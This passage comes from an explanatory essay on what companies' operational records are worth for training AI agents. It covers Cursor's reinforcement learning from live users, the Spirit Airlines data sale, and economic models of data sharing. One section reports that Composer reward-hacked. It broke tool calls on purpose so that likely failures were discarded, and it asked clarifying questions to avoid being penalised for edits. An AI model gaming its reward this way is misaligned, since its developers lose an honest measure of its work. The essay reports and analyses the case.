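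Most tickets would lose less information than this one, but removing names can still hide who had the authority to approve a repair, or whether the engineer who proposed it was a specialist or a trainee. It can also make records from different programs hard to connect, if the same person gets one label in Slack and an unrelated one in the code history. Giving each person one consistent false name preserves the connection, but makes it easier to identify someone from the overall pattern of their messages.

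The loss from removing private details is probably greatest where the work depends on them. 财联社 mentions customer information in Slack, trade secrets in recorded meetings and patients' details in medical companies' files. A claims handler decides a case on the date, place and injury, which are the facts most likely to identify the claimant. Software faults rarely depend on who reported them, which is one reason to expect code to make better training material than many other records.

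### Learning from live use

A provider that runs its own product can skip much of this reconstruction and learn from customers as they work. Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of doing this. Its Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

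They explain the reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the developer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing nothing whenever its estimate of p is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

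Training uses the policy gradient, a rule for raising the average reward. The direction of improvement is the average of R × ∇ log π(a | s), where s is the state of the developer's code, a is the suggestion, R is its reward and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave the suggestion. Cursor can estimate this average directly from what users accept and reject, but the suggestions must come from the current version of the model. After every update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and gather fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrived evenly through the day, the model would handle roughly 25 to 33 million of them in that time.

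An archive of old tickets, however large, cannot supply this kind of data because it records reactions to people's work rather than the model's. Only a company whose product is in constant use can collect reactions to its latest model, so training methods that need those reactions begin to reinforce the loop between quality and market share.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps developers but isn't the same as writing better code.

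Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens of user interactions, turned users' responses into rewards, updated the model and ran it through CursorBench and other tests before release. A cycle took about five hours, so Cursor could ship several versions a day. In a trial comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

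These gains are modest, but they come from real users and could accumulate over many cycles. The trial does not isolate the value of the live data, because Cursor did not report how much the model would have improved if it had been trained on simulated tasks with the same computing power.

### Why acceptance is an imperfect reward

A developer decides whether to accept a suggestion before anybody knows whether it works. If Tab proposed deleting the address check, a hurried engineer might accept, see O'Neill log in, and discover the flood of fake accounts a week later. By then, Tab would already have been rewarded for the wrong edit. Checking whether the edit stays in the code is better, but an edit may also stay because nobody looked at it again.

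Acceptance rate also favours trivial help. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could reward many short, simple suggestions. It began to also count how many characters developers accepted and kept. Its new model improved by 20% on that measure and by 12% on acceptance rate.

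Rejections are just as hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the software reports a rejection if the developer does not press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. If a developer stops to answer the phone, the suggestion is therefore treated as a bad one in training.

Models can also learn to collect the reward without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Without a correction, it would have edited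 less and less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work does not get done. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but that condition is crucial. Cursor's own monitoring caught the problem with the clarifying questions, whereas a company that watched only the reward might have concluded that its model was improving.

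Learning from live use also brings customers' confidential work close to the training system. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and has since renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). In the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent that August, Cursor engineers noticed a potential problem, and staff investigated whether customers' or other confidential material had gone to SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. A firm that is comfortable with a small software vendor learning from its sessions may not be comfortable with the vendor's buyer doing so.

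### Real records against substitutes

Providers can use simulated work instead of real records. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato, a San Francisco startup, raised $16 million in October 2026 to build simulated jobs for agents. Micro1's Roots is a simulated holding company where agents practise financial services and manage complicated calendars. Providers can also pay experts to write tasks or mark answers, as Thrive's accountants do for OpenAI.

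A provider could run the comparison that *MIT Technology Review* found missing in October 2026 by giving identical copies of one model the same amount of training on different material. One copy would practise on real tickets, another on tickets from an invented company and a third on tasks written by experts. The provider would then test all three on tickets from a firm whose records they had not seen. One experiment would not settle the question for every firm, because records vary so much. Nick Heiner, who runs work on simulated environments at the data company Surge AI, told the magazine that a deep and varied Slack archive from one firm may be more valuable than all the messages, emails and calendars of another, Newsroom America reports.

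Several published results are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Liu and colleagues tested agents that read the restored research records during the task but were not trained on them. Cursor's live trial compared a new version with an older one. Its announcement of Grok 4.5 gives no figure for how much the trillions of tokens of user data contributed.

Few companies can have more records of developers at work than Cursor, yet it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It reports that the new model is substantially better, though it also changed its training methods. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Even a company with many real records evidently still finds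 synthetic tasks useful, and agents are reducing the work engineers must do to create them.

Synthetic data can also depend on real data. Cursor makes many of its synthetic tasks by deleting features from real programs that already have good tests, so it needs working software but no record of how people wrote it. A provider that knows real requests are about 390 characters long can shorten its synthetic ones to match. A modest sample of real tickets might be enough to make many synthetic tickets realistic, in which case providers would want records from many firms but not much from each.

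Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and they consider simulated users' errors the main reason to train with live users. A synthetic O'Neill, for example, will probably describe his problem too clearly. Real records therefore seem most valuable for testing models and for showing how people ask, object and change their minds. They seem less valuable as bulk practice material, at least in coding.

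### Transfer between industries

Coding may be a poor guide to other work. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, a speaker named Cai discusses why agents master some professions earlier than others. Cai starts from a rule proposed by the researcher Jason Wei, that tasks are easier to train when their results are easier to verify. Cai then asks whether a task breaks down into steps that somebody can check, whether people agree on what counts as correct, and whether everyday work keeps producing new examples with verified results. Coding does well on all three. A test can show whether O'Neill can log in, but not whether a lawyer has drafted a sensible indemnity clause, and two good lawyers may disagree about it.

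Some lessons from the ticket would be useful almost anywhere. An accountant tracing a mismatch between two ledgers should also reproduce the fault before guessing at the cause, then check that the correction has not broken something else. Other lessons, such as how to close a case in a particular ticketing program, are useful only at firms that use the same software. Knowing which team looks after the login page is useless outside the firm.

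Evidence on the relative size of these portions is indirect. Dong and colleagues showed that learning from developers at Tencent helped developers at other firms, but that was transfer within one kind of work. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist. When it wanted Grok 4.5 to handle finance and legal work too, it added research papers, scientific problems and other knowledge work to the training data, which it would have had less reason to do if coding skill carried over by itself.

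Scores by field show the same pattern. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the newer Grok with its predecessor and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores below are percentages.

| Field and test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (CursorBench 4.0) | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Electrical engineering (EEBench) | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
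| Legal work (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Skills don't seem to carry over freely between fields, since the best model in one is not always the best in another. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 leads in software and clinical reasoning, but Grok 4.7 scores nearly three times as high as Fable in legal work. GPT-5.6 Sol is within five points of Grok 4.7 in software but has about an eighth of its legal score. Differences in each company's training data or in the tools and settings of each test could explain these gaps. But Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in every field. Cursor says the new model came from a larger base and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours, so some of the gain apparently came from general ability.

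A collection of records from many industries gives its owner an advantage over a specialist in one industry only when transfer between industries is partial. If transfer were complete, a provider could learn everything it needed from coding sessions, which it has in abundance, and would gain little from insurance claims. If there were no transfer, each industry's records would improve agents only for that industry, and a specialist with good claims files could match a provider that also held airline and hospital records. With partial transfer, airline records make a claims agent somewhat better but cannot replace the claims. The Grok scores are consistent with partial transfer. However, Cursor changed the model's size and the length of its training at the same time, so the scores cannot show how much a given set of records contributed.

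## What the data are worth and why firms agree to share them

AI companies now buy operational data, even though no published test shows how much it improves an agent. A firm offered free tools in exchange for its data can compare the offer with the prices these companies pay. The best-documented sale is of Spirit Airlines' records, because the bids, the contract and the objections are in court filings from the airline's bankruptcy.

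### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit, a low-cost American airline, entered bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It then began selling its remaining assets, including its internal records. According to filings described by PPC Land (2026), Google won an auction for the records on 14 August with a bid of $10 million. Mercor, a startup that supplies AI developers with human-labelled data, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

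The lot contained about 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts and 500 million records from Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. It also included nearly 38 million stored files, 667,563 IT tickets and 516 collections of source code totaling roughly 30 million lines. Spirit's engineers had left review comments on 43,170 proposed changes to that code. There were also 7.5 billion transactions from the revenue system, the oldest from 2008, and litigation files, budgets and board presentations from the legal and finance departments.

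Spirit left everything that came directly from customers out of the lot, including 97.5 million passenger profiles, about 31 million recordings of contact-centre calls and nearly 16 million customer chats. Google therefore got a thorough record of how the airline's staff dealt with each other, but very little of how they dealt with the public. The August contract allowed Spirit to sell its customer list separately to hotel and travel companies.

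The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* gives the order of the bids. Google opened at $5 million and Mercor answered with $5.2 million. Mercor then offered $7 million if it could take the raw records and remove the personal details itself, and Google closed at $10 million. There was also a third bidder, which ITPro could not name. Mercor's higher offer for the raw records suggests that they are worth more than cleaned ones, but the size of the premium is unclear because Mercor ended up as backup buyer for the cleaned records at more than $7 million.

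Micro1, the data company that also builds simulated businesses for training agents, sent Spirit's lawyers a higher bid of $12.5 million five days after the auction. Its chief executive, Ali Ansari, called Google's price "actually quite low" for a company that had operated for decades, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s attempt to buy Spirit Airlines’ data might come unstuck* (2026). Nancy Rapoport, a law professor at the University of Nevada, expected the court to reject the offer because Micro1 could have bid at the auction. The sale to Google went ahead at $10 million.

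By then the flight attendants' union had objected, and the judge, Sean Lane, had postponed the sale. Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, quotes the union's complaint that the contract's privacy terms protected consumers while "its payload is disproportionately employee-facing". In August the lot still included 175,658 employee records, the oldest from 1986, along with 3.4 million payroll records and staff tax forms. The union wanted Spirit to remove anything that could identify a member of staff, but it did not try to stop the sale.

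The union was particularly worried that the contract required the company removing the personal details to preserve "referential integrity", which means keeping records about the same person or event linked after the names are gone. These links make the archive useful for reconstructing pieces of work, but they could also let someone follow one unnamed employee through years of messages.

The union and Google settled on 9 November. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) lists the personnel records they agreed to exclude: medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. Google still gets most of what it wanted, including the messages, code and revenue data. It must keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to identify anyone in it, according to *Google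 agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026).

The settlement also addressed the weak point in the August contract, under which Google approved and paid the company that cleaned the data. Before that company can certify the data, an independent reviewer, whom the parties choose in consultation with the unions, must now examine the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*.

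Lane approved the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google on 17 November 2026. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) quotes one remaining critic, Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked and argues that each copy, licence or breach of a dataset gives someone a new chance to connect the data points. PPC Land reports that Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, noticed that Google has argued in competition cases that search data is nearly impossible to anonymise well enough to give to rivals. Workplace messages and search queries carry different risks, but Google's position in each case suits its interests.

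### What two cents a message leaves out

Dividing $10 million by 600 million emails and chat messages gives about 1.7 cents a message. The other offers produce similar figures.

| Offer | Amount | Per email or chat message |
|---|---|---|
| Google's opening bid | $5 million | 0.8 cents |
| Mercor's backup bid | $7.5 million | 1.25 cents |
| Google's winning bid | $10 million | 1.7 cents |
| Micro1's late offer | $12.5 million | 2.1 cents |

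This calculation assigns the whole price to the messages and nothing to the code, tickets, files and transactions, which were probably worth a good deal. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup in 2026, got about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 for its workspace data, according to Newsroom America. If Google had valued Spirit's records in the same proportions, everything except the code would account for $3.75 million, and the messages would be worth at most 0.6 cents each. One tiny startup is a poor guide to an airline, but the example shows how much the price per message depends on what else is sold with the messages.

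The $10 million is also less than Google's total cost, because Google pays separately to remove the personal details. It is probably less than the records are worth to Google, too. In an auction with rising bids, the winner only has to outbid the runner-up, so the final price depends more on Mercor's limit than on Google's. Google might have been willing to pay $11 million or $100 million.

Spirit was also in a weak bargaining position. It had to raise money for its creditors, the sale moved quickly, and it sold the records "as is", with almost no promises about their quality. The contract barred it from selling the same records to anyone else. A healthy firm could take its time and license its records to several AI companies, and might earn more in total even if each paid less than Google did.

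In the settlement, Google agreed to exclude the payroll, medical and disciplinary files, and the price stayed at $10 million. Those files therefore probably added little to what the data were worth to Google, which fits the idea that AI companies want records of how work is done rather than facts about the workers. But Google may also have been willing to pay more than $10 million from the start, and so accepted losing the files without a lower price.

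### Brokers and closed startups

Most sales of operational data involve much smaller firms. Micro1 usually pays up to $2 million for the records of a failed business, and most of its sellers were startups that had operated for a few years. Gizmodo, citing a Forbes report, says startups can get up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their emails and Slack messages.

SimpleClosure, which helps founders shut down their businesses, now regularly acts as an intermediary. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, told Forbes in spring 2026 that the company had processed nearly 100 deals over the previous year and recovered over $1 million for founders. By October, Asset Hub, its platform for selling code and workspace data, had handled more than 150 deals. At that point, 47% of SimpleClosure's deals included code or data, and the company expected to return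 more than $10 million to startups by the end of 2026.

The spring figures average roughly $10,000 a deal. If the forecast is right, the money returned to founders will grow about tenfold within a year, much faster than the number of deals. The figures come from the company and may not count the same transactions, but they suggest rapid growth from a small base. Spirit's price alone equals the total SimpleClosure expects to return.

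Brokers offer healthy firms far more than that. In pitches that WIRED reviewed, they promised one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, and a figure of $2 million appeared in one email, Newsroom America reports. These are opening offers from people who earn money if the firm signs, so they are probably closer to the top of the range than to the typical payment. The brokers also claimed that AI companies' spending on private data exceeds $45 billion, but WIRED mentions no evidence for this.

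A broker might pay a working firm more than one that has shut down, because a working firm's records are recent, its staff can explain them, and it can keep supplying new ones. A working firm may also want compensation for the risk that its data will help rivals. Spirit's price did not have to cover that risk because it had no business left for a competitor to damage.

Finished training material seems to be worth much more than raw records. The Next Web reports that Google was in talks to pay $1.5 billion for a 35-person startup that builds coding environments, which is 150 times what it paid for Spirit's archive. That price would also cover the startup's staff and methods, and the talks may not have led to a deal. Still, the difference suggests that much of the value comes from turning records into tasks with reliable graders. A firm selling its old tickets doesn't do that work, so it can't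 expect to be paid for it.

### The value of free tokens

OpenAI gives free usage in exchange for shared API traffic, and its larger customers can get 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. A customer that uses the full allowance every day gets 365 million tokens a year on the larger models and 3.65 billion on the smaller ones. For each dollar of list price per million tokens, the first allowance is therefore worth $365 a year and the second $3,650.

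OpenAI charges more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-5 mini cost $0.25 for input and $2 for output. The table below applies those prices to a firm whose usage is three-quarters input.

| Allowance | Free tokens a year | Average price per million | Value a year |
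|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, at GPT-5's launch price | 365 million | $3.44 | about $1,250 |
| Smaller models, at GPT-5 mini's launch price | 3.65 billion | $0.69 | about $2,500 |

The full allowance is worth about $3,800 a year. Customers in the two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of that, or roughly $940. Prices have changed since 2025 and vary between models within each group. But even if every model cost ten times as much, the full allowance would be worth about $38,000 a year, around a ninth of the lowest fee in the brokers' pitches.

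Few firms will get the full list-price value of the free tokens. The allowance resets every day, so a firm with uneven usage loses the tokens it doesn't use that day. A firm may also spend free tokens on experiments it would never have paid for, which makes them worth less to it than the list price. The tokens also cost OpenAI less than the list price, which includes its profit margin.

The free tokens are worth less than the cash fees mostly because the data are different. A broker wants a firm's confidential records, whereas OpenAI asks customers not to share confidential information. A developer's test prompts might be worth a few thousand dollars a year, and an archive of solved customer problems several hundred thousand. A firm that sends OpenAI confidential records anyway is probably giving away data worth far more than the tokens.

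The comparison also leaves out how long each deal lasts. A broker pays once for records that a firm took years to accumulate, while OpenAI's offer renews daily until the programme ends. Because several parties can use the same data, a firm might be able to accept both deals, unless it sells exclusive rights to one buyer, as in Spirit's sale.

These prices are what some buyers paid or offered, mostly to sellers who had little idea what the data were worth to the buyer. They don't measure what a firm's records add to a model. Equity deals like the one between OpenAI and Thrive Holdings are even harder to compare, because the parties exchange data, staff, technology and shares in one package.

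### Arrow's paradox and its reversal

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why information is difficult to sell. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and once they have it, they no longer need to pay. For example, an inventor who describes a new process to a factory owner to agree on a price has already given the process away.

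Sellers of operational data face a mild version of this problem. An AI company will want to look at an archive before bidding, because Slack histories vary so much in value. But a model could learn far less from a few sample tickets than from a million, so the seller can show a sample without losing much. A contract can also limit what the buyer does with the sample. Google and Spirit signed their confidentiality agreement almost two months before the auction.

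Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in an essay published in July 2026 that AI reverses the paradox, because it is the buyer who gives away knowledge. A customer firm pays for a model, but the model is of little use until the firm supplies its documents, explains its procedures and corrects the model's mistakes. From this, the provider, which also sells to the firm's competitors, may learn what makes the firm good at its work.

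An insurer testing an agent for settling claims has to try it on real claims, and its best adjusters have to explain what the agent got wrong. By the end of the trial, the insurer knows what the agent is worth. If the contract allows training, the provider has also learned how the adjusters work, and it keeps that knowledge even if the insurer never buys the agent or later cancels its subscription.

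The insurer is in a weak bargaining position both before and after the trial. Before the trial, it does not know what its adjusters' corrections are worth, while a provider that has run hundreds of trials has a much better idea. Afterward, the provider already has the corrections and no longer needs to pay for them. The insurer would therefore do best to negotiate training rights before the trial, despite knowing less then.

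Microsoft has a commercial interest in Nadella's argument. It sells cloud computing and software that businesses use to run and adapt models under their own control, so it gains customers when firms worry about giving their knowledge to a model company. A month earlier, Nadella had advised firms to own the loop through which their AI systems learn. Microsoft also benefits from the practice he warns about, since its subsidiary GitHub may train on some users' data unless they opt out. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument against the contracts.

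Providers can reply that they do not train on business customers' data by default. Under the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, the provider would not train its models on data from the insurer's trial unless the insurer had opted in. This is a strong answer for a firm that buys directly from one of these companies and whose staff use only the business account.

A provider's promise not to train on a firm's data doesn't cover employees who use personal accounts, or software vendors whose terms allow them to learn across customers. Because it covers only training, it also doesn't stop engineers whom the provider places inside the firm from learning how the work is done. And the firm has to trust the provider to keep the promise, since an outsider can rarely tell from a model's behaviour which records it was trained on.

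Excluding a firm's data by default also leaves the firm with something to sell, because the provider has to ask for the data. What the firm can demand in return depends on what other firms do.

### How sharing can leave every firm worse off

Suppose that 100 rival firms each decide whether to share their records with a provider. A firm that shares gets cheaper tools and better support, worth 3 to it. But its records also help the provider build agents that weaken every other firm's position, for example by teaching newcomers how to do the work. Each of the other 99 firms loses 0.05 as a result.

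A firm can control only its own decision. Whatever the others do, it is better off by 3 if it shares.

| Number of other firms that share | Result if this firm shares | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 99 | −1.95 | −4.95 |

So every firm shares. Each then gains 3 and loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, which leaves it 1.95 worse off than if nobody had shared. Sharing is still each firm's best choice, because its decision costs the other firms 4.95 in total and neither it nor the provider has to pay for that.

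The result depends on the numbers. With the same costs and only 61 firms, each would lose 60 × 0.05 = 3 and break even, and with fewer firms everyone would gain. A trade association negotiating for all 100 firms could refuse until the provider offered each of them at least another 1.95, which the provider never has to do if it negotiates with firms one at a time.

The sum also leaves out the provider and the public. If the provider earns more than 195 from the records, the deals create value overall, but the provider keeps it. If the firms lose because new competitors offer the same service for less, the firms' customers gain.

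In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and colleagues (2022) model a similar problem, in which a platform buys personal data from users who value their privacy, and one user's data help the platform predict another. The platform has to pay each user only for the additional privacy they lose by sharing. If other people's data have already revealed most of what the platform wants to know about a user, that loss is small, and so is the payment.

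The simplest case has two users. Each has a characteristic that the platform wants to estimate, and each can sell a noisy measurement of it. The characteristics have a variance of 1, and so does the noise. The correlation between the two characteristics is ρ. The platform's knowledge is the amount by which the data reduces its average squared error. If both users sell, it learns 2/(4 − ρ²) about each of them. If only the other user sells, it still learns ρ²/2 about the one who refused. The price it has to pay each seller is the difference between the two, multiplied by v, the value the user puts on privacy:

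price = v × (2/(4 − ρ²) − ρ²/2)

As users become more alike, the platform learns more about each of them and pays less. When the users are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the platform pays 0.5v to learn 0.5 about each. When ρ is 0.9, it pays 0.22v to learn 0.63 about each.

People who care little about privacy may sell data that exposes people who care a great deal, which can lead to too much sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues identify conditions under which shutting down the data market would make society better off. In their model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

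Rival firms resemble these users in that their records overlap. Two insurers that handle the same kinds of car accident have similar files, so a provider that has trained on one insurer's claims will pay less for the other's. The second insurer also gains less by refusing, since the provider already knows most of what its files would show. But the model is about privacy, and a firm's loss from sharing is commercial. How well the result applies to firms depends on whether a provider with one insurer's records can do without another's, which nobody has measured.

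*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to companies that use it to set prices and design products. Because each consumer's data helps predict the others' behaviour, the payment to each consumer shrinks as the number of consumers grows. In a large market, the intermediary keeps the whole value of the information.

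In this model, the intermediary does best by hiding individual consumers' identities while selling precise information about the market as a whole. Removing names therefore protects individuals but not the group. The Spirit settlement, for example, bars Google from identifying individual flight attendants, but an agent could still learn how flight attendants generally do their jobs.

### When sharing helps everyone

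A better tool can reverse the result of the example with 100 firms. Suppose each firm's records also improve the provider's agent for the other 99 firms, by an amount worth b to each. The net effect of one firm's sharing on each other firm is then b − 0.05, and if all the firms share, each ends up with 3 + 99 × (b − 0.05). This is above zero if b is more than about 0.02, so a fairly small improvement in the common tool would make universal sharing better than no sharing. That holds even when b is below 0.05 and each firm's records still do its rivals more harm than good.

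If b is above 0.05, firms may instead share too little, because each firm's sharing benefits the others and the firm gets nothing for that benefit. For instance, if b is 0.08 and sharing costs a firm 1 in legal work and risk, no firm will share without payment, although each would gain 1.97 if all of them shared. Anthropic's unpaid Development Partner Program is in this position if its participants' sessions improve Claude for everyone. Free tokens or a discount could then correct the shortage of data.

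The size of b is an empirical question, and it probably differs between industries. Software companies seldom compete on how well they fix login faults, so a coding agent that learns from one company's repairs can help the rest without hurting the first much. An insurer that assesses claims better than its rivals may depend on that skill for its profits, and an agent that learns from its adjusters' work saves them time but also gives competitors the same skill.

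Firms may not keep the benefit of a better tool even when it works well. If all 100 firms cut their costs by the same amount, competition will tend to push their prices down, and much of the gain will go to their customers. Sharing data could then benefit the public while doing little for the firms' profits.

### Sharing with a competitor

The examples so far fix the harm to rivals in advance. Economic models of competition derive it from the way firms set their output and prices. In a textbook version, two firms sell the same service, and the market price is 100 minus the total amount they sell. Each chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. If the firms' costs per unit are c₁ and c₂, the first firm's profit is:

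((100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3)²

A cut in a firm's own cost therefore helps it twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's cost hurts it. Sharing data is profitable for a firm as long as it lowers the rival's cost by less than twice as much as it lowers the firm's own.

Two equal firms, each with a cost of 40, earn 400 each. If they pool their records and both costs fall to 34, each earns 484. Suppose instead that the first firm has much better records and a cost of 34, while the second has a cost of 40. The first then earns 576 and the second 324. If pooling brings both costs down to 31, each earns 529, so the first firm will refuse unless it is paid, even though its own cost would fall. Pooling raises their combined profit from 900 to 1,058, so a payment of between 47 and 205 from the second firm to the first would leave both better off.

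Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) build a more general model of this choice in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*. It covers how the firms compete, how much additional data improves their machine-learning models, and how they negotiate over sharing. In the model, firms are more willing to share when their products are less similar, because a rival's improvement then takes fewer of their customers. They are also more willing when the learning task is harder, because a firm that can learn a task well from its own records gains little from anyone else's.

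An AI provider can become a competitor too. OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting firms, so an independent accountant who lets OpenAI train on its work may be helping businesses in which OpenAI has a stake. In the textbook model, an independent firm with a cost of 40 earns 484 when the provider's affiliate has a cost of 46. If sharing data cuts both costs to 36, the affiliate's cost falls by more than twice as much as the independent firm's, and the independent firm's profit drops to 455.

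The independent firm may still share its records, because refusing protects it only if the provider can't get similar ones elsewhere. If other accountants have already shared theirs, the provider may be able to cut the affiliate's cost to 36 without this firm's help. Refusing would then leave the independent firm with a cost of 40 and a profit of 348. Sharing would give it a profit of 455, which is still less than the 484 it earned before anybody shared.

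Jones and Tonetti conclude instead that firms in general sell too little of the data they own. In their model, the more data a firm sells, the more likely a competitor is to use it to replace the firm. The economy loses when firms hold data back because data is non-rival, meaning many firms can use the same data at once. Letting consumers own the data works better in the model, because consumers do not fear being replaced and sell to more buyers.

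Acemoglu and colleagues predict too much data sharing and Jones and Tonetti too little, mainly because they differ on who is harmed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, much of the harm from selling data falls on the firm that sells it, which makes the firm cautious. In *Too Much Data*, much of it falls on people who had no say in the decision. A firm with unusual methods and a few close rivals is closer to Jones and Tonetti's model. An ordinary firm in a crowded industry, whose records resemble everyone else's, is closer to *Too Much Data* and is likely to accept a low price.

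Firms can also share data with each other instead of with a provider. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, study two competitors that try to predict a consumer's tastes while facing a third company with more and better data. Simple sharing rules are optimal or close to it. Depending on the case, the two competitors pool all their data or one gives all its data to the other. A stronger outside rival makes them share more under some conditions and less under others.

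A group of regional insurers could pool their claims files in this way to train their own agent. Under the model, they have some reason to cooperate, but the model leaves out the cost of building the agent, which may be the larger obstacle for small firms. It also assumes that the firms know how much their data improve their predictions. Real insurers would have to agree on how to divide the gains before knowing whether pooling would produce any.

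## How a lead in data can feed on itself

If the regional insurers never agree to pool their claims files, each may hand its files to an AI provider separately, and the provider will hold the combined data. Its lead over rival providers will grow only if the files make its agent noticeably better and that improvement brings in more customers. The economist Andrei Hagiu, quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, considers it "usually wrong" to think, as many executives do, that this cycle runs until competitors fade away.

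### The learning curve

An agent usually improves quickly with its first records and slowly after that. A simple formula captures the pattern:

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

n is the number of records, a sets the size of the error that data can remove, and b sets how fast that error falls. The floor is the error that remains no matter how much data the provider has, for instance on claims where good adjusters disagree.

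The table assumes a = 1 and b = 0.5, so quadrupling the records halves the avoidable error. It compares a leader with a rival that has a quarter of its data. Both have the same error floor, so the floor doesn't affect the gap between them.

| Rival's records | Leader's records | Rival's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

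The leader has four times the data in both rows, but its advantage shrinks from 5 points to half a point. A customer would notice a 5-point difference but might not notice half a point.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on b. Jones and Tonetti fitted similar curves to published image-recognition results and got an average b of 0.082, so doubling the data removes only about 6% of the error. On such a curve, the leader's gap narrows from 7.4 points to 5.0 over the same range. Slow learning makes a lead in data last longer, because a rival that doubles its records hardly catches up. It also means each extra customer firm's records add little to the leader's agent.

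### When a small gap still matters

The average error can hide large differences on rare cases. Suppose one type of claim turns up once in 10,000 files. The rival with 10,000 files has seen it about once, and the leader with 40,000 has seen it about four times. If the curve applies to each type separately, the rival's avoidable error on that claim is 100% and the leader's is 50%. One such type barely affects the average. But if half of all claims are of types this rare, each unlike the others, the leader's overall error is about 25 points lower. This may be true of injury claims, but not of password resets.

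New tasks also reopen the gap. When an insurer launches a new kind of policy, nobody has claims records for it yet, and the provider with four times as many insurers collects them four times as fast. For a while, the first row of the table describes the two providers again. In a field that changes often, this may be the case much of the time, and the leader's current customers then matter more than the data it has already collected.

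Agents also work in long chains of steps, so a small difference in error rate can become a large difference in finished jobs. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A rival that errs on 1% of steps finishes 37% of its jobs (0.99^100), while a leader that errs on 0.5% finishes 61%, a gap of 24 points.

More data eventually closes this gap as well. With error rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the two agents finish 90% and 95% of the 100-step jobs. But customers may respond by assigning jobs of 1,000 steps, which returns the success rates to 37% and 61%. A lead in data could last as long as customers keep giving agents longer work. The calculation assumes agents never notice their own mistakes, so it overstates the gap for agents that check and correct their work.

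### From a better agent to more customers

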